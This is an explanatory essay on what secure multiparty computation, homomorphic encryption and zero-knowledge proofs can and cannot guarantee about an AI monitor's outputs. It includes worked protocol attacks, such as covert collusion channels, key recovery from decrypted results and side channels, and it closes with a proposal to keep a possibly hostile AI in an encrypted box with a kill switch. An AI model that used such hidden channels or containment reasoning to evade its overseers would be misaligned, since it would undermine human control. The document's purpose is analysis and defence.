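# What cryptography does and does not guarantee about the outputs of an AI monitoring system

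## The monitoring system and the point where its output leaves the computation

An AI monitoring system processes records about people, such as messages, payments or images, and reports what it finds to someone who can act on it. Most of the people in the records have done nothing that would interest an investigator, so even a monitor that works well processes a lot of private information about innocent people. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have developed ways of computing on data that the computing parties cannot read, with precise guarantees, many of them mathematically proven. But someone must be able to read the result for the monitor to be useful, and from then on the guarantees cover much less.

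### One million accounts and one investigator

Suppose a chat service with one million accounts wants to find users who are planning violence. The account holders are the *data subjects*, the people whose records the system reads. The company is the *operator*, which chooses an AI model and runs it on the records. The model is the *monitor*. Its reports go to a human investigator, the *recipient*, who decides what to do.

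The United Nations' *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), a guide for statistics offices, similarly distinguishes between input parties who supply data, computing parties who process it and result parties who receive the output. One organisation can hold several roles. If the investigator works for the chat company, the operator and the recipient have the same employer, which makes it harder for either to act as a check on the other.

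The monitor can report in three formats. An *alert* is a single bit per account, yes or no. A *score* is a number, say from 0 to 100 in whole steps, for how strongly the record suggests a threat. A *written report* is up to 200 words of prose about one account, with reasons. The simpler formats resemble tools already in use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, along with human review, among the company's means of detecting content that may break its rules. A newer OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

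Now take one account, number 417,203, whose holder has spent a week writing violent messages that may be a threat or may be fiction. With cryptographic protection in place, the record travels like this:

1. The messages enter the computation in protected form, either encrypted or split into random-looking pieces on separate computers.
2. The monitor processes them. Its intermediate values stay protected as well.
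3. The monitor produces an alert, which at first is just as unreadable as the messages.
4. The holder of the key decrypts the alert, or the holders of the pieces put them together, and the investigator sees that account 417,203 has an alert.
5. The investigator dismisses the alert, looks further into the account, bans the user or calls the police.

The *output boundary* lies at step 4, where the result becomes readable to the recipient. Its position doesn't depend on physical location, so the investigator may sit in the same building as the servers. Cryptography restricts who can learn what up to step 4, and what happens at step 5 depends entirely on people and their rules.

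OpenAI's practice shows how much depends on them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that reviewers can dismiss a flagged case, ban the user or refer the case to law enforcement. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts the referrals at roughly 15 to 30 a year. The company had contacted police about a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not about a teenager in Texas who role-played one in detail. It also did not report a user whose descriptions of gun violence alarmed its employees. Months later, in February 2026, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since said that it would refer that account today. The new policy changes only step 5, since a monitor would give the same messages the same alert under either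 policy.

### What the three techniques are for

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can see in full. Each record is split into shares that individually look random, and the parties compute on those shares. Two or three separate organisations could run the monitor jointly, and no single one could read a message.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party compute on data without decrypting them. The result is encrypted under the same key, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. The chat company could therefore run the monitor on a cloud provider's machines without revealing the messages or alerts to the provider.

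A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the secret data that make it true. The operator could use one to show that an alert came from the approved model and not from a secret substitute.

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, described how secure multiparty computation could help police investigate someone who has robbed three banks. To find out whose phone was near all three, police traditionally collect the records of the nearest cell towers, which cover tens of thousands of people, and search them. With secure multiparty computation, they can learn only the names that appear in all three sets of records, perhaps one or two people. This greatly benefits the tens of thousands whose records the police no longer see, but it changes little for the people still on the list, who may include a courier whose route passes all three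 banks as well as the robber.

### Five components, a letter and a dog

Garfinkel later helped turn this line of thought into a general framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses the term *structured transparency* for the aim of allowing desired uses of information while preventing misuse. It divides the problem into five components and illustrates each with the example of sending a letter.

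| Component | What it provides | In the letter | In the chat service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | Others can process information that they cannot read | The envelope | The machines that run the monitor cannot read the messages |
| Output privacy | The reader of a result cannot work back to further facts about the inputs | The writer leaves sensitive details out | The investigator cannot reconstruct messages from the alerts |
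| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The messages really came from account 417,203 |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how the information was processed | The wax seal | The approved model produced the alert |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can rely on the flow keeping to its intended use | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | The operator cannot add a new recipient on its own |

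The letter analogy is weak in places. A letter undergoes no computation, so its signature and seal serve nearly the same purpose, and Trask and colleagues concede that the two kinds of verification can be hard to tell apart in such cases. They differ for an AI monitor, because the wrong model can process genuine messages and the right model can process forged ones. Even together, the two checks don't establish that the alert is correct. The Open University's *Structured Transparency* has a better analogy for flow governance, a safe that has a separate lock for each party and opens only when all the keys are present.

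The bomb-sniffing dog is a closer analogy for monitoring. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. Garfinkel points out that if the dog never makes a mistake, the officer learns the one fact that matters for security. The search is also accountable, because the owner can see the dog sniff the bag and hear whether it barks. The holder of account 417,203 cannot observe the monitor this way, and zero-knowledge proofs are partly an attempt to solve that problem.

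Once the monitor flags an account, though, an investigator opens it, so privacy depends heavily on how often the monitor is wrong. A monitor that wrongly flags one account in a thousand would lead the investigator to open about 1,000 innocent accounts in the chat service. The image classifier that The Indian Express reported on flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. This makes each flag about twice as likely to be right, and reviewers look at far fewer innocent pictures. The gain came from a better model, and encryption could not have produced it.

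### Why hiding the inputs does not protect the output

Input privacy does not guarantee output privacy. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that builds privacy software, illustrates this with a variation on the letter example from its *Structured Transparency*. Suppose the letter is addressed to the mailman's mother, and she reads it aloud to him. He learns its contents, but nobody has violated input privacy, which protected the letter only until it was delivered. The United Nations handbook includes the same limit in its definition of secure multiparty computation: no participant learns anything about the others' inputs except what follows from the output alone.

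That exception can be large. OpenMined gives the example of a survey of 1,000 students. The surveyor computes their average age under encryption, without seeing any individual answer, and gets 27. He repeats the survey without one student and gets 26.98. All 1,000 ages add up to 27,000 and the remaining 999 to about 26,953, so the missing student is about 47. (OpenMined's text says 20, which must be a mistake, since leaving out a younger student would have raised the average.) The encryption did not fail either time. The leak came from two results that the surveyor was entitled to see. Differential privacy, which adds measured noise, can limit this sort of inference.

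An alert on account 417,203 is supposed to single out one individual, so output privacy for this kind of monitor can mean at most that the investigator learns the alert and little else about that person. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) discusses an easier case, a therapy app whose developer wants to check that its model keeps to quality guidelines without learning anything specific about any user. The developer can use totals and averages, which are supposed to hide individuals, but an investigator cannot use them to identify a dangerous user.

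### Copying, bundling and watching the watchers

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty of controlling information to three problems. The *copy problem* is that whoever shares a piece of information loses technical control over it. Laws may forbid the recipient to pass it on or misuse it, but nothing in the information itself prevents that. The *bundling problem* is that one fact often comes attached to others. A driver's licence shows a name and an address to a doorman who needs to know only whether the holder is old enough, and a date of birth cut out of the card would convince nobody. The *recursive oversight problem* arises when a third party steps in to prevent misuse: the overseer now has access to the information too, and somebody has to watch the overseer. (Bluemke and colleagues add an *edit problem*, that a recipient cannot tell whether someone altered the information on the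 way.)

Surveillance is a large-scale bundling problem. A camera at the front door records every passer-by to catch the rare burglar, and OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* puts the useful share of the footage at 0.01 per cent. Cryptography helps a great deal because the monitor can search everything and release only one bit. But a single bit is hard to act on, and an investigator who has to decide whether to call the police will want reasons. OpenAI says it has people review flagged activity in context because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. The 200-word report supplies reasons by linking some of the private details to the alert. Pressure for more detailed outputs is therefore likely to come from conscientious investigators as much as from careless ones.

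The tools also support recursive oversight in ways that older institutions could not. An auditor can test protected data for fraud or bias and learn only the result. Secret sharing lets several organisations hold the data together, either with a veto for each or with a rule that a set majority must agree before anyone computes or decrypts. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* treats this as a genuine solution to the problem. That holds as long as the shareholders do not collude, but the arrangement governs the data only while they are in shares. The shareholders cannot veto what an investigator does after reading an alert, such as making a phone call.

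Trask and colleagues say the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and arguably should not be. OpenMined explains that computers work by making copies, so software that stopped people from copying a file would have to control nearly everything their machines do. The entertainment industry tried something similar with digital rights management, software that restricts what a buyer can do with a song or a film, and it gave central authorities power over other people's devices. A ban on copying would also hurt the people it was meant to protect, because they need to keep copies of what others send them.

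Elsewhere OpenMined writes that secret sharing does solve the copy problem. Both claims are true, but this one applies before the output leaves the computation and the other applies after. A computer that has only random-looking shares of a message has nothing worth copying. The investigator has a readable alert, and could write it down, photograph the screen or remember it. Cryptography can keep the number of readable outputs small and determine who gets them first, but it cannot retract them once they are released.

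When the alert on account 417,203 appears on the investigator's screen, three questions remain. The first is what it reveals about the account holder, alone or combined with other alerts and what the investigator already knows. The second is how it influences the reader, since the same person may decide differently after seeing a score of 87 than after reading a fluent paragraph about the same messages. The third is what the investigator, or anyone who later gets a copy, does with it.

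## What secure multiparty computation proves

Suppose the holder of account 417,203 also uses two other chat services, and each of the three companies has counted the violent messages this person sent on its service last week. The counts are 12, 7 and 23. The companies agree that a high total would justify a closer look, but none wants to show its count to the others. *Additive secret sharing*, one of the simplest forms of secure multiparty computation, lets them compute the total without revealing the individual counts.

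### Adding three numbers in shares

Companies A, B and C each split their count into three shares that add up to the count when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. For example, a count of 12 can be split into 58, 91 and 63, which add up to 212. Each company picks two of its shares at random from 0 to 99 and calculates the third.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
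| A splits 12 | 58 | 91 | 63 |
| B splits 7 | 34 | 80 | 93 |
| C splits 23 | 75 | 16 | 32 |
| Subtotal | 67 | 87 | 88 |

A keeps 58 and sends 91 to B and 63 to C. B keeps 80 and sends 34 to A and 93 to C. C keeps 32 and sends 75 to A and 16 to B. Each company then adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. These subtotals add up to 67 + 87 + 88 = 242, or 42 in two-digit arithmetic, which is the correct total. Real systems use a much larger range of numbers so that the true total never wraps around.

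Company A has now seen 34 from B, 75 from C and the subtotals 87 and 88. These numbers don't help A guess B's count, because A would have been just as likely to see them if B had counted 20 messages and C 10. A does know that the other two counts add up to 30, because it can subtract its own 12 from the total of 42, and any protocol that announces the total would reveal this.

### The ideal world and the simulator

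To prove that a protocol is secure, cryptographers compare it with an imaginary *ideal world*, in which an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's input, computes the result and hands each party its prescribed output. The *functionality* specifies exactly what the outsider takes in, what it computes and who receives what. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives the standard criterion that a real protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in it than in the ideal world.

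The proof constructs a *simulator*, an algorithm that gets only the inputs and outputs of the parties under the attacker's control and produces a fake record of everything those parties would have seen. If nobody can tell the fake record from a real one, the attacker gained nothing from the real messages, since it could have produced such a record itself.

For company A, the simulator gets the input 12 and the output 42. It splits 12 at random, as A would, and generates two random incoming shares. It then computes A's subtotal, picks a random subtotal for B, and sets C's subtotal so that the three add up to 42. The simulation is perfect in this case because every possible record has exactly the same probability as in the real protocol.

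Most protocols need a slightly weaker standard. Take two parties with inputs x and y, where the first should receive f₁(x, y) and the second f₂(x, y). The protocol is secure against a curious first party if an efficient simulator, given only x and f₁(x, y), produces a record that no efficient test D can distinguish from the real one:

|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated) = 1]| < μ(n)

Here n is the length of the cryptographic keys, and μ(n) is *negligible*, meaning that it falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as n grows. The condition must hold for all inputs, and D sees the parties' outputs together with the record. A matching condition protects the first party from the second. For attackers who break the rules, the definition requires that for every attacker on the real protocol there is a simulator that achieves the same effect in the ideal world, where it can only choose the corrupt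 parties' inputs and, in some versions, stop the computation early.

This standard catches faults that are easy to miss, including several that Lindell and Pinkas describe as recurring in published protocols. Suppose five parties add their numbers in a ring. The first party adds a random mask to its number and passes the result on, each of the others adds its own number, and the first party removes the mask at the end. If the second and fourth parties share what they saw, they can find the third party's number by subtracting what the second sent from what the fourth received. They could not have learned this from the total alone, so no simulator can reproduce what they saw.

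Another mistake is to compare two lists by exchanging hashes, which are short fingerprints of each entry. Anyone who receives the hashes can uncover names by hashing every likely one and looking for matches. Phone companies that tried this in Garfinkel's bank-robbery example would expose even more, because there are few enough phone numbers to hash them all.

### What follows, and who has to be honest

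The comparison guarantees privacy because a party in the ideal world receives only its output. It guarantees correctness because the incorruptible outsider always computes the function as specified. Correctness here means only that the protocol computes the specified function, so a monitor that mistakes fiction for a threat makes the same mistake under a flawless protocol. The comparison also guarantees *independence of inputs*, since everyone in the ideal world submits an input before anyone sees an output. Privacy alone does not ensure this. Lindell and Pinkas point out that with some encryption schemes a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning the amount.

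These guarantees depend on the kind of attacker. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn from whatever it sees, while a *malicious* party may deviate from it in any way. The three-company sum is secure against semi-honest companies, even if two of them pool their records, but not against malicious ones. C can wait to hear the subtotals 67 and 87, work out that the true total is 42, and announce 46 instead of 88. The sum is then 200, which counts as 0, so the user appears to have sent no violent messages. In the ideal world C could also lie about its count, but it would have to choose the lie without knowing the total.

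Better protocols prevent this, and in principle they exist for every efficient computation. If fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt, the honest ones always get their results. The limit rises to just under half if the parties have a broadcast channel. Once half or more may be corrupt, an attacker can take its own output and stop the protocol before the others get theirs, and security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which cryptographers believe but cannot prove. Two companies that jointly run a monitor are always in this position, because one corrupt company is half of the parties. If all the companies collude, they can combine their shares and read the messages.

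### Running a language model in shares

A sum needs hardly any communication. Running a language model also requires multiplying hidden values, which the parties cannot do separately. The usual solution is to prepare in advance shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x by y, the parties reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and each party can then calculate a share of xy from those differences and its shares of a, b and c. Each multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers, and a language model multiplies hidden values many millions of times for a short passage. Comparisons and other non-linear steps take even more work.

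*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports how much time and key material two semi-honest servers that do not collude need to run a language model. The servers took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, with LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model that is small by current standards. They also used up 160 gigabytes of key material, which they had to generate beforehand and could not reuse. Sigma, the earlier system that served as the paper's baseline, needed 12.5 seconds and 175 gigabytes.

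At that rate, one pair of servers would need about four months and 160 petabytes of keys to read 50 words from each of the chat service's million accounts. More machines would shorten the wait, but a week of one user's messages is usually much longer than 50 words, and a written report needs another pass through the model for every token. BERT-base, a far smaller model of a kind that suits classification, processed 128 tokens in 1.1 seconds with 13.7 gigabytes of keys. For now, a monitor that runs in shares is therefore more likely to be a small classifier producing alerts or scores. Even that would be slower if the servers belonged to organisations in different places. Ma and colleagues project about 10 seconds for BERT-base over a wide-area network.

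Part of the system's running time comes from preventing leaks. Without padding, the size of some steps would vary with secret random values and reveal something about the text. Padding these steps to a fixed size raised the time for one typical step from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

### Why the harms carry over

If all of this works and the investigator receives exactly the output that the functionality specifies, the definition of security has a consequence for everything that happens next.

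1. The simulator gets the output. For company A it got the total 42, and without that number it could not have produced a convincing record. Whatever follows from the output was therefore permitted from the start.
2. Let G be any efficient procedure that the recipient applies to what they have seen, such as guessing the account holder's religion or deciding whether to call the police. Suppose G led to some harm noticeably more often after the real protocol than after the simulation. Running G and checking for the harm would then be an efficient test that tells the two apart, and the definition says that no such test exists.
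3. The bound is on the absolute difference, so it applies in both directions. If G does harm in the ideal world, it does harm just as often in the real one, give or take a negligible amount.

Lindell and Pinkas state that an attacker can do no more harm in the real world than in the ideal one. We can infer from their definition that the attacker can also do no less harm if the protocol runs to the end, because the recipient then has the same output in both worlds and can do the same things with it. Applying this argument to an investigator is also an inference, since it treats a person's reaction to an alert as an efficient procedure. Background knowledge makes no difference, because the definition for malicious attackers explicitly lets the attacker bring side information to both worlds.

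In an extreme case, the functionality could give the investigator every message in full. A protocol for this would satisfy the definition just as well as one that releases a single bit. The simulator would be easy to construct, because the messages would be part of the output.

Lindell and Pinkas give a more modest example, in which two people compute the average of their salaries. If one of them earns 50,000 and the average is 62,000, that person can work out that the other earns 74,000. The protocol leaks nothing, but "the output itself reveals everything". Secure multiparty computation protects the process of computing and doesn't limit what people can infer from the result. If two of the three chat companies collude, they can also learn the third's count, since A and C can subtract 12 and 23 from 42 to get B's count of 7.

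Before using cryptography to compute a function, someone must decide whether the function is safe, meaning that its output reveals nothing sensitive. This approach works well for hospital statistics. But no choice of protocol can make an alert about one person safe in this sense, so the operator has to justify the disclosure on other grounds.

### False inputs and repeated questions

Secure multiparty computation is designed to give the same result as a trusted third party that computes on whatever inputs it receives, even false ones. If two people use it to find out only which of them earns more, either can enter an inflated salary. Similarly, a company could enter messages the user never wrote into a monitor and obtain a correctly computed alert.

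A party can also use false inputs to learn about the other parties' data. In the bank-robbery example, someone who controls one of the three lists of phones could replace it with a list of journalists' phones, and the result would show which of those journalists had been near the other two banks. The parties can require a digital signature on every input and check it inside the computation, which takes some extra computation. A signature ties the messages to an account, but it doesn't show whether their author meant them.

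Even when all inputs are honest, a recipient who may ask more than once can sometimes work out an individual input, as in the survey of students' ages. Suppose the investigator can see only totals over at least nine accounts. If ten accounts' scores total 412, and the total without account 417,203 is 325, the investigator can subtract to find that account's score, 87.

*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) uses the same trick to show that a minimum group size is not enough. Two groups don't even need to differ by one person. If A + B = 50, B + C = 90 and A + C = 60, then A must be 10.

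Dekker and colleagues also simulated networks in which participants could not choose the groups. They assumed a perfectly secure summation protocol, which let each participant learn only the sum of its neighbours' private values. Three colluding participants with 15 neighbours between them, following the rules and using no outside knowledge, worked out at least one neighbour's exact value 11 per cent of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. An investigator usually has some outside knowledge, and one who can choose the groups needs only two sums to work out an exact value.

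Restricting the available sums can help protect individual values. Dekker and colleagues prove that if the shortest loop in the network has 2k links, fewer than k colluding participants can never recover a value exactly. But the proof assumes that the participants know nothing beyond the sums, so the guarantee is weak against an investigator who has other information from a case file.

Cryptographers have *composition theorems* about running protocols one after another, but these do not rule out such attacks. The sequential version that Lindell and Pinkas describe concerns a larger protocol that calls on an incorruptible outsider for some of its steps. The larger protocol stays secure when a real secure protocol replaces each of those calls. Two secure sums in a row are therefore as safe as asking the outsider for both sums. The outsider would answer 412 and 325, so the simulator for the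 combined run gets both numbers and can reproduce an attack that uses them. According to Dekker and colleagues, composability ensures that nothing leaks beyond what the outputs imply, but these attacks use only what the outputs imply.

A privacy board would presumably reject a functionality that returned both totals at once, but it could easily approve them one at a time. To prevent this, the functionality would have to keep a record of earlier questions and refuse any new one whose answer, combined with the earlier answers, would single someone out. A network of equals may have nobody to build this in, but the operator of a monitor could. Information theory and differential privacy also provide ways to bound the total leakage from many outputs, but the protocol's security proof does not.

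### Passing on what one is allowed to know

Laud and Pankova point out in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties* that the standard definition assumes a single attacker who controls all the corrupt parties. Corrupt parties can therefore share everything they know in the ideal world too, and a secure protocol does not stop them.

The security definition doesn't count it as a breach if an honest party learns too much. Laud and Pankova describe an attack in which one party deliberately generates a weak key. A second party encrypts a secret with it and sends the result to a third, who can then read the secret. The attacker learns nothing, but the third party now has data that it never wanted and may have to delete from its systems. That would be awkward for a company that had agreed to help run a monitor on condition that it never saw a message.

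Some protocols do restrict collusion. The classic example is poker, where two players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large and illegal advantage. Players who are kept apart can still collude if they play through a cryptographic protocol, because secure protocols need random numbers, and a player can choose "random" numbers that encode a card. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) set a stricter standard in *Collusion-Free Protocols*. In their ideal world, each player sits in a Faraday cage and can communicate only with the dealer. A protocol is *collusion-free* if it gives the players no further means of communicating during the game.

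Lepinski and colleagues put all the randomness into a preparatory phase, before any player has seen a card. The players exchange sealed physical envelopes, so that each ends up with secrets that no accomplice could have known in advance. Once the game begins, everyone communicates by public broadcast, and each move a player might choose has exactly one valid message. If a player sends any other message, the honest players abort. This works for every finite game in which all moves are public, and the researchers prove that none of these conditions can be dropped in general. Ordinary draw poker qualifies, but there is no collusion-free protocol for a variant in which the others see only how many cards a player exchanges, and not which ones.

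*Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) found a gap in this standard. For example, a mediator might accept a 200-bit message from one player, return a random 100-bit password, and give the message to any player who presents that password. If the players have no other contact, the sender's accomplice cannot guess the password, so the protocol counts as collusion-free. But if they can exchange 100 bits some other way, the sender can pass on the password and the accomplice can collect all 200 bits of the message. A *collusion-preserving* protocol lets the players communicate no more than their outside channels and the functionality already allow.

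Alwen and colleagues show that collusion-preserving computation requires whatever connects the parties to keep them isolated, supply independent randomness and be programmable. In their construction, a semi-trusted mediator meets these requirements, and every message passes through it. If the mediator is dishonest, the protocol falls back to ordinary security, which permits collusion. Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2022), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, call the assumptions behind all the earlier solutions arguably unrealistic.

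Companies that jointly run a monitor could use such a mediator to keep one another from hiding messages in the protocol traffic. The mediator would not help with the investigator, who reads an alert only after the protocol has finished. Lepinski and colleagues accept that participants may talk freely before and after the protocol runs, since no protocol can control what happens outside it.

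## What homomorphic encryption keeps hidden, and until when

Secure multiparty computation needs several organisations that keep their shares apart, whereas homomorphic encryption lets a single cloud provider run the monitor. The protection then depends on one secret key, so it matters who holds the key and what they do with the results.

### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

Craig Gentry built the first *fully* homomorphic scheme, meaning one that can carry out any computation, in 2009. A year later, van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, described a version that needs only school arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks a random number q and a small random number e and calculates

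c = m + 2e + pq

The key holder decrypts c by dividing it by p and taking the remainder, which is m + 2e. Because 2e is even, an odd remainder means the bit m was 1.

Take p = 101. With e = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. With e = 2 and q = 5, the bit 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. The provider gets 714 and 509 and can calculate with them without knowing p.

| The provider calculates | Result | Remainder after division by 101 | Decrypted bit |
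| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 714 + 509 | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |
| 714 × 509 | 363,426 | 28 | 0 |
| 714 × 714 | 509,796 | 49 | 1 |
| 714 × 714 × 714 | 363,994,344 | 40 | 0 |

Adding two ciphertexts adds the bits they encrypt (with 1 + 1 = 0), and multiplying the ciphertexts multiplies the bits. These two operations are enough to build any computation with a fixed number of steps, including running a language model.

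The last row is wrong, since 1 × 1 × 1 is 1. The cause is the *noise*, the small amount by which a ciphertext exceeds a multiple of p. The noise in 714 is 7 and the noise in 509 is 4, which gives 11 after the addition and 28 after the multiplication. Multiplying three copies of 714 gives noise of 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. This is more than 101, so division by 101 leaves a remainder of 40, which is even, instead of 343, which is odd. (The published scheme also allows negative noise, which halves the limit.) A larger p allows more multiplications, but for any fixed p, a long enough computation makes the noise exceed the limit.

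Gentry's solution is *bootstrapping*. Decryption is a computation, so the provider can carry it out under encryption. The provider receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run decryption on the noisy ciphertext, without seeing the key or the bit. The result is a new encryption of the same bit, with noise that doesn't depend on how noisy the old one was. The provider can repeat this as often as the computation requires.

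Bootstrapping works only if a scheme can run its own decryption procedure on encrypted data and still perform one more operation. The integer scheme falls slightly short of this, so van Dijk and colleagues first simplify its decryption. The resulting scheme is far too slow for practical use. Their suggested settings make a ciphertext roughly λ⁵ bits long, where λ is the security level. At λ = 100, encrypting a single bit takes ten billion bits, which is more than a gigabyte. Later schemes produce much smaller ciphertexts.

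### What the security proof covers

The guarantee is defined by a guessing game. An attacker without the secret key picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which it is. The scheme is *semantically secure* if no efficient attacker can guess right noticeably more than half the time. A monitor whose output is a single bit needs this standard, because if the company always encrypted an alert as 714, the provider would soon learn to recognise it. Every encryption therefore uses fresh random values of e and q.

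For the basic integer scheme, van Dijk and colleagues prove that breaking this guarantee is at least as hard as finding p from a list of numbers close to multiples of p. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that when the numbers are large enough, although anyone could find a p as small as 101 by trial and error.

The proof doesn't show that the provider ran the monitor. Van Dijk and colleagues define security without reference to the algorithm that computes on ciphertexts, because that algorithm is public and uses no secrets. In the public-key version of the scheme, anyone can encrypt a bit, so the provider could skip the work and return a fresh encryption of 0 for each of the one million accounts. The company would decrypt every result as "no alert", and the secrecy guarantee would still hold. To rule this out, the company would need a separate proof of correct execution.

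A dishonest provider could also learn what users wrote by watching how the company acts on decrypted results. It could return the first encrypted bit of a user's message in place of the alert. If the company automatically suspends every account with an alert, the provider can infer that the bit was 1 when the account disappears. By repeating this with other bits, it could slowly read messages without breaking the encryption. The guessing game doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that the attacker never sees the effect of a decryption. An investigator who checks the messages before acting would make the attack much harder.

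Even if the provider is honest, the guarantee covers a result only while it is encrypted. Like the ideal-world definition, the guarantee does not limit what a reader can infer from an alert after decryption.

### Who holds the key

The key that decrypts the alerts also decrypts the messages, so the choice of key holder determines who is protected from whom.

If the chat company holds the key, the encryption hides the messages from the cloud provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider's machines. It doesn't protect account holders from the company, which can decrypt a week of messages from account 417,203 whether or not the monitor produced an alert.

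If the data subject holds the key, the operator learns nothing, not even whether there was an alert. That could work well for a service that warns people about scams in their own inbox. It is useless for finding people who are planning violence, because they have no reason to pass on an alert about themselves. The operator is also at risk, because users can query the model repeatedly to copy it or to find wordings that avoid an alert.

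A key holder may even learn about the model from a single ciphertext. Decrypting 363,426 with the key 101 reveals the noise, 28, as well as the bit 0, and the noise depends on which operations the provider carried out. A scheme with *circuit privacy* prevents this, because the result reveals nothing about the program except its output, even to someone with the secret key. Van Dijk and colleagues treat circuit privacy as an additional property that ordinary semantic security does not provide.

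A group can also split the key among its n members so that at least m of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on an online forum, proposes this for a very capable AI. Custodians would watch the AI's inputs and outputs, and if it misbehaved they would destroy enough pieces of the key to make its outputs permanently unreadable. For the chat service, the company, a court and a privacy organisation could each hold a piece and agree to decrypt only alerts.

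This arrangement can protect account holders from the company, but the custodians need a way to check where each ciphertext came from. Semantic security means that they cannot tell an encrypted alert from an encrypted piece of a message, so without that check they would help decrypt a message that the company submitted as an alert.

### When a decrypted result gives away the key

In some schemes, a decrypted result can also reveal the secret key, and with it all the data that the encryption was protecting.

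These schemes compute on approximate numbers. The best known is CKKS, from 2017, which researchers often use for machine learning because neural networks tolerate small errors. CKKS treats the encryption noise like a rounding error and leaves it in the decrypted result. The integer scheme shows why this is dangerous. Suppose decrypting 714 and 509 returned the full remainders, 7 and 4, and the company shared these with the provider. The provider could subtract them to get 707 and 505, and the largest number that divides both is the key, 101.

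CKKS has a more complicated key but a similar weakness. Subtracting the decrypted result from the ciphertext removes the noise that was hiding the key. Li and Micciancio (2020), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, turned this into a practical attack. The attack is passive, so the attacker follows every rule and only looks at decrypted results. They tested it on major open-source libraries, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, with ordinary calculations such as means and variances, and recovered the complete key quickly and with high probability.

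The older security definition did not cover the problem because it was designed for exact schemes. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the OpenFHE encryption library, explains that in an exact scheme an attacker could work out the additional information alone, so receiving it does not help. But a CKKS result contains noise that the attacker could not have predicted.

Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition called IND-CPA-D, where the D refers to decryption. The attacker again submits pairs of messages and guesses which member of each pair the scheme encrypted. The attacker can also request computations and see the decrypted results, as long as both sets of messages should give the same answer. A scheme passes if these results don't help the attacker guess.

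*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues) shows how to make an approximate scheme meet this standard. Before sharing each result, the key holder adds enough fresh random noise to hide the noise that came from the encryption. This makes the result less accurate, although a score in whole steps from 0 to 100 can tolerate more loss of precision than a scientific calculation can. The operator also needs a reliable limit on how much noise the computation produces, because if the key holder adds too little, part of the leak remains.

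Exact schemes also need carefully chosen settings. An attacker who made the ciphertext 714 knows that multiplying three copies gives noise of 343. If the attacker then learns that the product incorrectly decrypted to 0, they can infer that p is smaller than 343. Real systems have to make such errors extremely rare.

OpenFHE describes the affected uses as special practical applications. The attack requires one party to hold both a ciphertext and its decrypted result, so a company that keeps its decrypted CKKS scores to itself is safe from it. But a company might easily store those scores in a case-management system hosted by the provider that holds the ciphertexts. Without the added noise, the provider could then recover the key and read every message.

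### Running an untrusted AI under encryption

Encryption normally protects data from whoever runs the computer, but Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using it to protect people from the program being run. He imagines an AI called Hal that is far more capable than its makers and possibly hostile. Its makers want Hal to design a successor that an automatic test can certify as friendly, without letting Hal influence the world in any other way.

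1. The researchers encrypt Hal and run it on a machine that is isolated from the secret key.
2. Hal writes the code of its proposed successor to an output channel, which stays encrypted.
3. The researchers destroy Hal and run the friendliness test on the code, still under encryption.
4. They decrypt a single bit, which says whether the code passed.
5. If it did, they run the successor under encryption and decrypt only its output.

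The argument for safety follows from semantic security. If Hal could detectably affect the outside world during the first three steps, an observer could tell Hal's encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument also covers the heat and radio waves given off by the machine running Hal, because that machine processes only ciphertext. The computer that handles the secret key is more vulnerable, since its emissions might leak the key. Christiano suggests using a quantum computer for those operations, or shredding the key, which would require further cryptographic tools.

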